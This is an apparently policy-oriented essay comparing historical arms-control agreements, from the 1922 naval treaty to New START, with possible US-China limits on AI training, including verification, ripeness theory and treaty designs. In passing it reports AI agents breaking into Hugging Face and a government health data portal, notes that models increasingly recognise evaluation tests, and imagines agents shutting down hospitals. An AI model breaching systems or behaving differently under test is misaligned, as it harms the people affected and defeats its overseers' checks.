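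Russia moved in the other direction and began deploying a new MIRVed missile, the Yars, in 2010. China has since put MIRVs on some of its land-based missiles, and India tested one in March 2024. In 1968 an agreement between Washington and Moscow would have covered every country that could soon build such a missile. A new ban on land-based MIRVs would also have to include at least China.

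## Rivals that agreed after long arms races

Washington and Moscow missed their best chances to stop the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles, but they later reached other arms agreements, as the naval powers had in 1922. Some of these agreements destroyed weapons that both sides had already paid for. The five cases below are the strongest historical evidence against the claim that an arms race ends the chance for restraint. The second column counts from when all the rivals were competing in that weapon.

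| Agreement | Length of the race | What it limited or destroyed | What had changed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 5 years | Battleship tonnage; surplus ships scrapped | Cost, public opinion, British fear of coming third | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Test bans, 1963, 1974 and 1996 | 14 years before the first | Tests above ground, then large underground tests, then all tests | Fallout, the Cuban missile crisis, better seismology | The 1963 ban is still in force; the 1996 ban never took effect |
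| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | About 15 years | Missile launchers frozen; missile defences nearly banned | Satellites, rough parity, the cost of defence | The freeze ran out in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 11 years | 2,692 missiles destroyed | A new Soviet leader who accepted inspectors | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | More than 30 years | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | The Cold War was ending | Expired in 2009; New START replaced it and expired in 2026 |

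### Battleships and the cost of building them

The United States and Japan began large naval programmes during the First World War and continued them afterwards, forcing Britain to try to keep up. According to the U.S. Navy, President Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than 50 first-line ships, and the American fleet would have surpassed the British one. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes the race as a heavy burden on all three treasuries at a time when the public, especially in the United States, wanted disarmament.

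The new American president, Warren Harding, also had something to gain at home. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, he resisted a Senate demand for a conference, gave in as disarmament grew popular, and then used the conference to reassert his leadership. On 12 November 1921 his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building capital ships (the largest warships) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6.

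The United States, Britain and Japan signed a naval treaty 12 weeks after their conference opened. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets eventual ceilings on capital ships of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Governments had six months to make most surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The treaty provided for no inspectors and hardly needed them, since a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard and is hard to hide.

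Britain still had the largest fleet, but it preferred equality with the United States to a race in which it might finish third. Japan was harder to satisfy because its navy calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had reached much the same conclusion, so the American delegation insisted on 60 percent. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. The ban partly made up for Japan's lower tonnage, because an American fleet crossing the ocean without well-equipped bases would arrive weaker.

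Governments scrapped ships as the treaty required and cut their naval budgets. Competition moved to cruisers, smaller ships that the treaty limited in size but not in number. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit them. The London conference of 1930 succeeded, allowing Japan almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall but little more than 60 percent in the heavy cruisers that admirals cared about most.

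### Why Japan left

Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff. Admiral Kato Kanji had declared that "war with America starts today!" when Japan agreed to 60 percent, and he spent the next decade organising against the treaty's supporters. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to push the London treaty through. A gunman shot him weeks after he won approval for it, and he died months later. Kato Kanji's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

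Japan followed the Washington treaty's rules for leaving. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, and its obligations ended on 31 December 1936, according to the UK Parliament treaty record. Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted the decision in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but conceded that any nation had the right not to renew. In January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of talks on a replacement after the United States and Britain refused to accept equal fleets.

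*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that the Japanese navy had good institutional reasons to oppose the limits, and that the real failure was that it could impose its view on the government. The U.S. Naval Institute article also blames the United States and Britain, whose leaders were confident of winning a race and sent less senior delegates than in 1930.

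Economic thinking had also changed. In the 1920s political leaders thought cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they saw warship orders as a way out of the Depression. In this respect AI today looks more like 1936 than 1921, because a government that counts on data centres for growth doesn't save money by signing a limit.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, an opinion piece that opposes formal limits on AI, treats Japan's exit as a warning. It argues that the treaty favoured the country willing to leave, because the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The ban on fortifications did leave the American navy without the Pacific bases it wanted. But Japan left openly, and Congress had approved more than a hundred new ships before Japan gave notice. Hamaguchi had argued that Japan could not win an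 unrestricted race, which suggests that the 60 percent ratio was better for Japan than what it could have achieved by building.

Two years' notice was useful because warships take a long time to build. It would do little for the kind of AI pause in Gan's model, where a rival could catch up within a year.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear powers stopped testing before they had a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would halt testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The halt began after seven months of hurried tests and lasted nearly three years under two American presidents, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A treaty might have been harder to abandon, but the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify one.

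The difficulty was underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell apart from small earthquakes. Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow said the inspectors would be spies. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking about two or three.

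That month Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, claimed that the chief American delegate, Arthur Dean, had privately accepted three inspections a year. Dean (1963) denied it in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* and explained his own figures. He wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 such tremors a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, which would have meant up to 20. In November 1962 Dean told Kuznetsov that better detection methods might allow eight to ten. Kuznetsov refused and said that national instruments were enough. Dean objected that with two or three inspections a year, the Americans would hardly dare use one for fear of having none left.

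The number of inspections did affect the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose instruments record 60 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 43 percent chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 74 percent and ten visits 86 percent. Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious sites. But seismologists could not say whether 43 percent was enough to deter Moscow, or whether 74 percent would satisfy the American senators who had to approve the treaty.

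Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The change in the American figure supports him, since Dean was still asking for eight to ten inspections in January 1963 and his government was asking for seven within weeks. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that each government had conceded the other's main point, with the Americans accepting that a few inspections would be enough and the Soviet Union accepting that inspectors would not ruin it. This slightly understated the gap, because the two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty.

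The two sides never closed the gap, but in July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, an alternative Western governments had long offered. Negotiators in Moscow signed the treaty 21 days after they first met, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. They could move quickly because they had been arguing about the subject for nearly a decade and had dropped the part that needed inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders.

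Advances in seismology slowly made it possible to limit underground nuclear tests by treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to enforce the limit. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. An international group of scientists also spent two decades designing and testing a worldwide detection network, which became the basis for verifying the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests.

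The monitoring network works, and better instruments have removed most of the old objection about verification. But the 1996 test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and several other countries whose approval it requires have not ratified it.

### What satellites could count

Before 1960 the United States had no reliable way to count Soviet missiles without sending aircraft over Soviet territory. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down one of these aircraft, a U-2, and the resulting quarrel wrecked a summit on disarmament. That August an American satellite returned its first photographs. Satellites could photograph missile silos, submarine yards and the large radars that missile defences need, without either government having to admit foreign inspectors.

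The limits in SALT I depended on what satellites could see. The agreement froze missile launchers, which are large and easy to count, but not warheads, which are hidden. The United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. It had taken more than a decade for this method of spying to become an accepted part of an agreement.

The Soviet Union had nearly caught up by then. The United States had kept the same number of long-range missiles since 1967 while the Soviet Union built quickly, so a freeze would no longer leave Moscow far behind. Meanwhile, American planners had lost hope of defending cities against missiles. A defender needed at least one interceptor for each incoming warhead, and an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors.

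In 1967 the Americans asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and he refused. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each, and the Americans closed theirs soon after finishing it. The second attempt therefore achieved nearly everything the Americans had wanted in 1967. But neither country had built much, and missile defences had turned out to be a poor investment. Governments will find it harder to give up AI systems that work.

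### Letting inspectors in

Satellites had trouble finding mobile missiles. Verifying limits on them, as on warheads, required inspectors on the ground, whom Moscow had long refused to admit.

The next dispute was over mobile missiles. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed mostly at western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to put 572 American missiles in Europe unless negotiations removed the threat. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles, and Moscow refused. During a walk in the woods near Geneva the following summer, the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise that would have left each side 75 launchers in Europe. The American negotiator was Paul Nitze, who had argued against postponing the hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Both governments rejected the deal, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November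 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

Four years later Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection. The treaty went much further than the failed compromise of 1982, making it the clearest case of a window that reopened on better terms.

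Historians still argue about why. Supporters of the build-up say that the American missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain, since the fastest of them could reach Soviet territory in minutes. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused for decades. Counting missiles at a base takes little technology, so most of what changed was political. If an older colleague had been in power instead of Gorbachev, the missiles might have stayed.

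START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, reflected the same willingness to limit long-range forces, after negotiations that began in 1982. It required each side to cut to 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, under agreed counting rules. It also halved the number of the largest Soviet missiles and provided for the warhead inspections that START II was later to rely on.

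The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, partly credits the treaties. But the stockpile peaked more than a decade after SALT I. The early limits restrained some kinds of growth, and the large cuts came only after relations had improved.

### The expiry of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

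In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said it sounded like a good idea. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

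According to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, China had about 410 warheads in 2023, compared with about 3,700 in the United States, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Chinese officials say that the two larger powers should cut first. To get around this, a scholar cited in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China could accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which it is unlikely to exceed anyway. The article warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

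On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the result "woefully insufficient" and noted that no negotiations on new limits had begun. The association campaigns for disarmament, so it judges such meetings by a high standard. The United States and Russia still carry out several older measures, such as telling each other before they launch certain missiles.

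A late agreement can therefore lapse, and by then the parties may need a different one. The United States no longer wants a treaty with Russia alone, and China, which it wants to include, has never accepted the principle of such a treaty. The measures that survived were the easiest to keep. If AI follows the same course, a hotline could outlast every limit on training.

### The treaty that hid a weapons programme

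Japan announced its departure from the naval limits, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972, and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The R Street Institute presents secret violation as the more dangerous failure, because the countries that kept their word could not see it. South Africa and Iraq also broke the ban.

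In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and publicly accused the Soviet Union, but they could not prove it. R Street's claim that the other parties never saw the cheating coming is therefore too strong. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed.

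The treaty also did less harm to the honest parties than R Street suggests. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, because he thought the country did not need such weapons. A secret Soviet programme would have been just as dangerous without the treaty, though the treaty did give Moscow cover and may have made other governments slower to look for violations.

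The convention had no inspectors, and inspection would have been difficult. As Daley explains, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, whereas a missile silo is large, fixed and useful for little else. Companies also keep trade secrets in the buildings that inspectors would need to visit. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections but failed in 2001, partly because of commercial secrecy and partly because of ordinary disputes over issues such as export controls.

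Daley places large AI clusters between silos and fermenters, because they are easy to find, like silos, but can do both civilian and military work, like fermenters. R Street claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but this ignores chips. A cap on the largest training runs would be closer to the missile treaties, while a ban on research that fits on a few machines would be closer to the biological weapons treaty and could fail in the same way.

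### What these cases leave out

The five cases are in the table because they ended in agreement, so they show that rivals can agree late but not how often they do. Coe and Vaynman consider arms control rare. Britain and Germany tried to limit their fleets before 1914 and failed, and their race ended in a world war. No treaty has limited the shorter-range nuclear weapons that American officials now complain about.

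The nuclear cases also depend on luck. The Cuban missile crisis, which helped bring about the 1963 treaty, could have started a nuclear war instead, and late agreements come only from races that avoid such a disaster first.

The largest difference between the nuclear races and AI is time. The nuclear races lasted long enough for leaders to die, economies to fail and scientists to spend 20 years on a detection system. Daley points out that AI doesn't allow that much time. During the two and a half years of the SALT I talks, the number of American long-range missiles stayed at 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines, although the number of warheads on them grew. At its latest growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about elevenfold over the same period. A proposal based on the number of chips at the start of such talks would be badly out of date by the end.

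Negotiators have sometimes worked much faster. The naval powers' talks in 1921 and 1922 took 12 weeks, and the test ban talks in 1963 took three. In both cases the principle was settled or simple, and each side could see for itself whether the other complied. An AI agreement could move as quickly only if officials had designed the inspections beforehand.

In most of these cases, governments had a financial reason to agree. Battleships and missiles earned no revenue, so a treaty that scrapped them saved money. A treaty that left data centres idle would instead reduce revenue. But governments can reassign chips to permitted work, whereas missiles such as the SS-20 had little peaceful use.

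### Whether parity helps

Historians of arms control usually see rough equality between rivals as helpful. Britain accepted the naval treaty because it guaranteed parity with the United States, and Moscow accepted SALT I after it had nearly caught up, so neither had to give up a chance of catching up. Japan's case also supports this view. Japan signed the naval treaty with an unequal ratio, but resentment of the ratio helped the treaty's opponents there destroy it 14 years later.

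In Gan's model equality has the opposite effect, because near-equals have less time to respond to a breakout. But that result is about keeping an agreement once both sides have signed, whereas equality makes one easier to reach, because both can accept the same ceiling. Nuclear powers could reach an agreement as equals and still keep it, because a small secret lead was worth little. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one secretly builds another 100. Its rival can still destroy its cities in reply, so the cheat has gained almost nothing, and the honest side has years to notice. In the model, too, equal rivals can pause for longer if winning takes a longer lead.

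Daley doubts that the same would hold for AI. He notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race which might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. Fearon, by contrast, thinks nuclear arsenals would still protect a country that fell behind in AI. If he is right, the United States and China could wait until they were closer to parity and then agree on equal limits, much as the superpowers did in 1972. If he is wrong, waiting for parity would mean negotiating when a few months of cheating could decide the outcome.

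The United States now has about sixteen times as much compute as China. An equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up nearly all its advantage. A ratio that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing much as 10:6 looked to the Japanese navy. A ceiling well above China's current level, like the limit of 700 missiles and bombers, might suit Beijing, but it would restrain only the United States until China approached it.

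## Signing early, late or on a trigger

A government has little reason to accept a ceiling on AI while it expects to do better without one. The political scientist William Zartman based a theory of negotiation on the same reasoning. In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985), a book about conflicts in Africa, he argued that rivals will ignore even a fair proposal until their conflict is "ripe".

### When a conflict is ripe

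A conflict is ripe when both sides are in what Zartman called a mutually hurting stalemate and both see a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side expects to win by trying harder, and both find the deadlock painful. Seeing a way out means believing that a settlement is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts, since a government that is losing but expects to win has no wish to negotiate. Zartman thought ripeness was necessary for serious talks but did not claim that it guarantees an agreement. For example, two governments could start serious talks and then find that neither can check the other's data centres.

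By this standard the AI race is not ripe, because both governments still hope to win it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and guesses that China's chips are "many years behind".

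The AI race has begun to cause harm, though not much. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. But neither the United States nor China has suffered serious damage, and the race brings in revenue. Unlike a war, which hurts both sides every day, an AI race may seem to be going well until something goes badly wrong.

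Suppose a group of AI agents shuts down hospitals in Ohio and Guangdong in the same week, and neither government can say whose agents they are. Both governments' advisers report that any lead would last a few months at most. Engineers have tested a monitoring device at one data centre in each country, and both sides trust it. The conflict would then be ripe for negotiation. Without the device, the two governments would be just as frightened but see no way out, and they might spend the next year racing to build defences instead.

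Critics say that ripeness is much easier to see afterwards. People call a conflict ripe or unripe depending on whether talks succeeded, so the theory can never be wrong. The arms control cases fit the theory suspiciously well. The missile crisis frightened both leaders before the 1963 test ban, while American officials in 1952 and 1969 still valued their lead. Zartman answered that an observer can look for evidence in advance, such as officials admitting that they cannot win.

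The psychologist Dean Pruitt proposed a different correction, measuring each side's readiness separately and as a matter of degree, so that strong hope of a good settlement can make up for mild pain. On his account, a cheap and reliable way to verify an AI agreement might lead governments to negotiate before any disaster did. Other critics worry that the original idea encourages people to wait for a good moment instead of preparing one. This is the most serious complaint for AI, because the monitoring devices take years to develop.

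### Where the diplomacy stands

The current talks began at the Beijing summit of May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings Institution, 2026). The two sides held their first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

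Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a regular U.S.-China dialogue on AI, with a meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. Neither government said which incidents would count.

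Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably count. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack would have met Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its companies report incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff.

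On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to use the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, and exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these aims would limit what either country may build. Bessent also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

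Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep a human involved in every major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting says AI should stay under human control but does not mention limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

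Trump's own position is unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the same week, he said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI.

Two governments that would keep humans in charge anyway give up nothing by jointly declaring it. MacCarthy and Schonander make this point about Biden and Xi's similar declaration in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's policy depended on the other's. The Shenzhen understanding looks much the same. If so, it isn't mutual restraint, because neither side holds back on condition that the other does.

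The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public account of that meeting or its results. It may have happened quietly, or the two sides may have postponed it.

The AI dialogue is part of trade negotiations that are going through a difficult period, and it could easily fail if the trade truce does. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington has announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

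Military contacts run separately from trade negotiations and have been growing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two November meetings, one on crisis communications and one on unsafe encounters between the two armed forces. Officials are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though disagreement within the American administration has slowed it. These channels would suit a rule about military AI better than a trade negotiation would.

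### A first step or a substitute

The R Street Institute cites the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington as a channel that was valuable in crises and was never meant to produce treaties. But the two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In September 1971 they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed SALT I.

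These dates do not show that hotlines lead to limits, because in both years the superpowers were already negotiating limits and the smaller agreements came out of the same effort. The United States and China are not negotiating any limit on AI. Bessent says that the Shenzhen understanding does not change the competition, and McGuire thinks that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

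For now, the dialogue is closer to a substitute for limits. It gives both leaders something to point to when people at home ask what they are doing about AI, and they give up nothing for it. It could also weaken the case for limits, because if the channel works, the two governments will contain some accidents that would otherwise have frightened them into negotiating.

Parts of the channel could still be useful later. Triolo thinks it needs a law that makes companies report incidents, and such a law would also help to enforce a training cap. Engineers who compare ways of testing models may come to agree on what counts as a dangerous result, which any treaty with a capability threshold would need. Either government could show that it wanted more by moving the talks out of the trade negotiations and giving them technical staff, or by proposing a joint test of an inspection method.

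### Halting soon, in stages

People who want limits on AI disagree about when the limits should start. The MIRI draft treaty proposes the earliest start. Its best argument is that nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Stopping too late could be catastrophic, which is far worse than losing money and delaying useful products by stopping too early. Delay also makes a ban on research harder to verify and gives more countries time to get close to the forbidden capability.

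The draft's early stages, confidence-building and transparency, suit present conditions better than its final terms do. The incident channel could be an early stage, and a joint register of AI chips could come next, since it would not limit anything by itself.

However, stages take time, and a fixed cap meanwhile weakens as methods improve. Governments would therefore need to set the cap at a level that suits the year it takes effect.

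The main objection is that neither government wants this. No leader who hopes to win the race will accept a ban on training models like those the public can already download. Some American politicians are close to MIRI's position but don't control policy. One of them, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote in November that a pause cannot wait until 2027. A very early halt would also have to last a long time, because safety researchers would start with weaker models to learn from. Amodei makes this argument about 2023.

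Supporters of an early halt see a missed first window as a serious loss but not a reason to give up. But the longer governments waited, the more intrusive a treaty would have to be, and eventually one government would refuse to admit the inspectors the treaty required.

### A deal in 2029 and a halt in 2035

Plan A starts later and lets AI improve under joint supervision between the agreement in 2029 and the halt in 2035. The plan's main attraction is this six-year interval, during which both countries keep most of the economic benefit, inspectors have time to learn their work, and safety researchers can study far more capable systems.

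It also requires less of governments when they sign. They would agree to a shared pace, which a leader can present at home as controlled progress. The next American president takes office in January 2029, so the date at least leaves room for US policy to change.

The agreement then has to last for 11 years, until the planned restart in 2040. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 74 percent chance of lasting until the planned halt and a 57 percent chance of lasting until the restart. At 10 percent a year, the chances fall to 53 and 31 percent. These rates are illustrative, but Plan A's planners consider a breakdown a greater danger than secret projects. The later a breakdown came, the faster the race that followed would be.

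Plan A already assumes that no deal is signed before 2029, so in that sense it is a plan for a second attempt. Missing 2029 as well would shorten the supervised period. The plan halts AI development at the level of top human experts. If unrestrained racing would reach that level in 2032, a deal signed in 2031 would leave one year to train inspectors before the halt. A deal signed in 2033 would be too late to halt at that level, so the two governments would have to accept a higher ceiling or shut down systems that companies and armies already used.

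### Signing now and stopping at a threshold

Governments sign a conditional treaty before its limits take effect. They agree to halt dangerous training if AI comes close to a defined threshold, and can allow it until then. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has promoted a treaty of this kind since 2024. Under its proposal, government AI safety institutes would judge when developers were getting too close to losing control of their systems.

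The best argument for a conditional halt is that governments can sign one even if they disagree about the danger. Suppose North thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will reach the threshold in the next ten years, and South thinks there is a 70 percent chance. Each loses 10 by halting, and gains 15 from having halted if AI does reach the threshold. The table shows what each government expects to gain, assuming that a conditional halt works as well as an immediate one.

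| | Halt now | Halt only at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **North (10 percent)** | 0.1 × 15 − 10 = −8.5 | 0.1 × (15 − 10) = 0.5 |
| **South (70 percent)** | 0.7 × 15 − 10 = 0.5 | 0.7 × (15 − 10) = 3.5 |

South would accept either treaty, but North would accept only the conditional one. North signs because it doubts it will ever have to give anything up under the treaty, and South signs because it expects to need the protection.

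The weak point of signing on a trigger is the assumption that a conditional halt works as well as an immediate one. The treaty takes effect when the leading side is most tempted to ignore it, because that side will be close to whatever prize it thinks the race offers. The leader can dispute the test results that are meant to trigger the halt, and tests are becoming less reliable as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic also made a conditional promise to pause, and later withdrew it.

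The trigger also has to come early enough, and a threshold that is early enough at signing can be too late by the time it is used. Suppose developers would reach the danger point 12 months after crossing the threshold. Evaluators test every three months, so they may notice the crossing up to three months late. Governments then argue about the result for two months and take another month to stop the training runs. In the worst case, the halt comes six months after the crossing, with six months to spare. But if AI has begun to speed up its own development and developers reach the danger point in four months, the same halt comes two months too late.

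A conditional treaty therefore needs some obligations from the first day. Governments would have to count their AI chips, admit evaluators and agree on the tests before the threshold was near. These duties would be much less burdensome than a halt, but they would intrude just as much on company secrets, and a treaty that seems easy to accept may fail for that reason.

Missing the first window would do less damage to an agreement triggered at a set threshold than to an early halt, as long as AI had not reached that threshold. Governments could sign the same text a year later, though they would have a year less to prepare. If AI passed the threshold before they signed, they would have to choose a higher one, and the systems they had meant to prevent would already exist.

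### Talking without limits

The R Street Institute wants the two governments to keep talking and to sign nothing that constrains AI development. Its strongest argument is that if a rival can break the rules unnoticed, a limit holds back only the country that obeys it. Crisis channels and voluntary norms don't carry that risk. The institute also objects to the Treasury leading the American side, because finance officials may want commitments that look good at a summit in a field they don't understand.

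MacCarthy and Schonander also want a modest dialogue, but they put more weight on its content. They propose regular exchanges between technical experts on a short list of risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or weapons, and AI failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these risks and reduces them. They call this arrangement "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that neither government adopts a safeguard only because the other does. They allow that the dialogue might cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models after the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

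They also want both countries to send senior officials and technical experts. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade and politics.

This approach is realistic about what governments would accept in 2026, and it gives each side a clearer view of the dangers. But it does nothing to slow the race, and trust will probably grow more slowly than the stock of chips.

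A second difficulty is that the Brookings commentary would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models from the talks, to keep them from turning into a negotiation. But these are the things the two governments could trade. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 in return for a ban on new Pacific fortifications, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a limit on training without some comparable gain. McGuire, whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants talks to lead to some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States, though he too would leave out export controls.

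R Street regards a missed chance to sign limits as a good result and would regret only a missed chance to talk. Brookings treats a late agreement as normal, because trust has to come first. Neither approach would help much if a government decided in 2030 that it needed a limit after all. The government would know more about its rival's safety tests, but it would have no agreed way to count chips or inspect a data centre.

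### Terms that leave a way back

Whenever governments sign, the agreement's terms affect how easily they can try again if it ends. Earlier arms treaties differ a good deal in how long they were meant to last and how a party could leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Unlimited | Three months |
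| SALT I freeze on launchers, 1972 | Five years | Six months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited, with a review every five years | Six months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months |
| New START, in force from 2011 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months |

A fixed period makes an agreement easier to sign, because a doubtful government knows when it will be free again. But the agreement lapses if nobody acts, and as the end date approaches, each side has a reason to prepare for the race that may follow. New START's text allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so by 2026 they could not extend it again and would have needed a new agreement. If a treaty instead continues unless a party objects, inaction keeps it in force.

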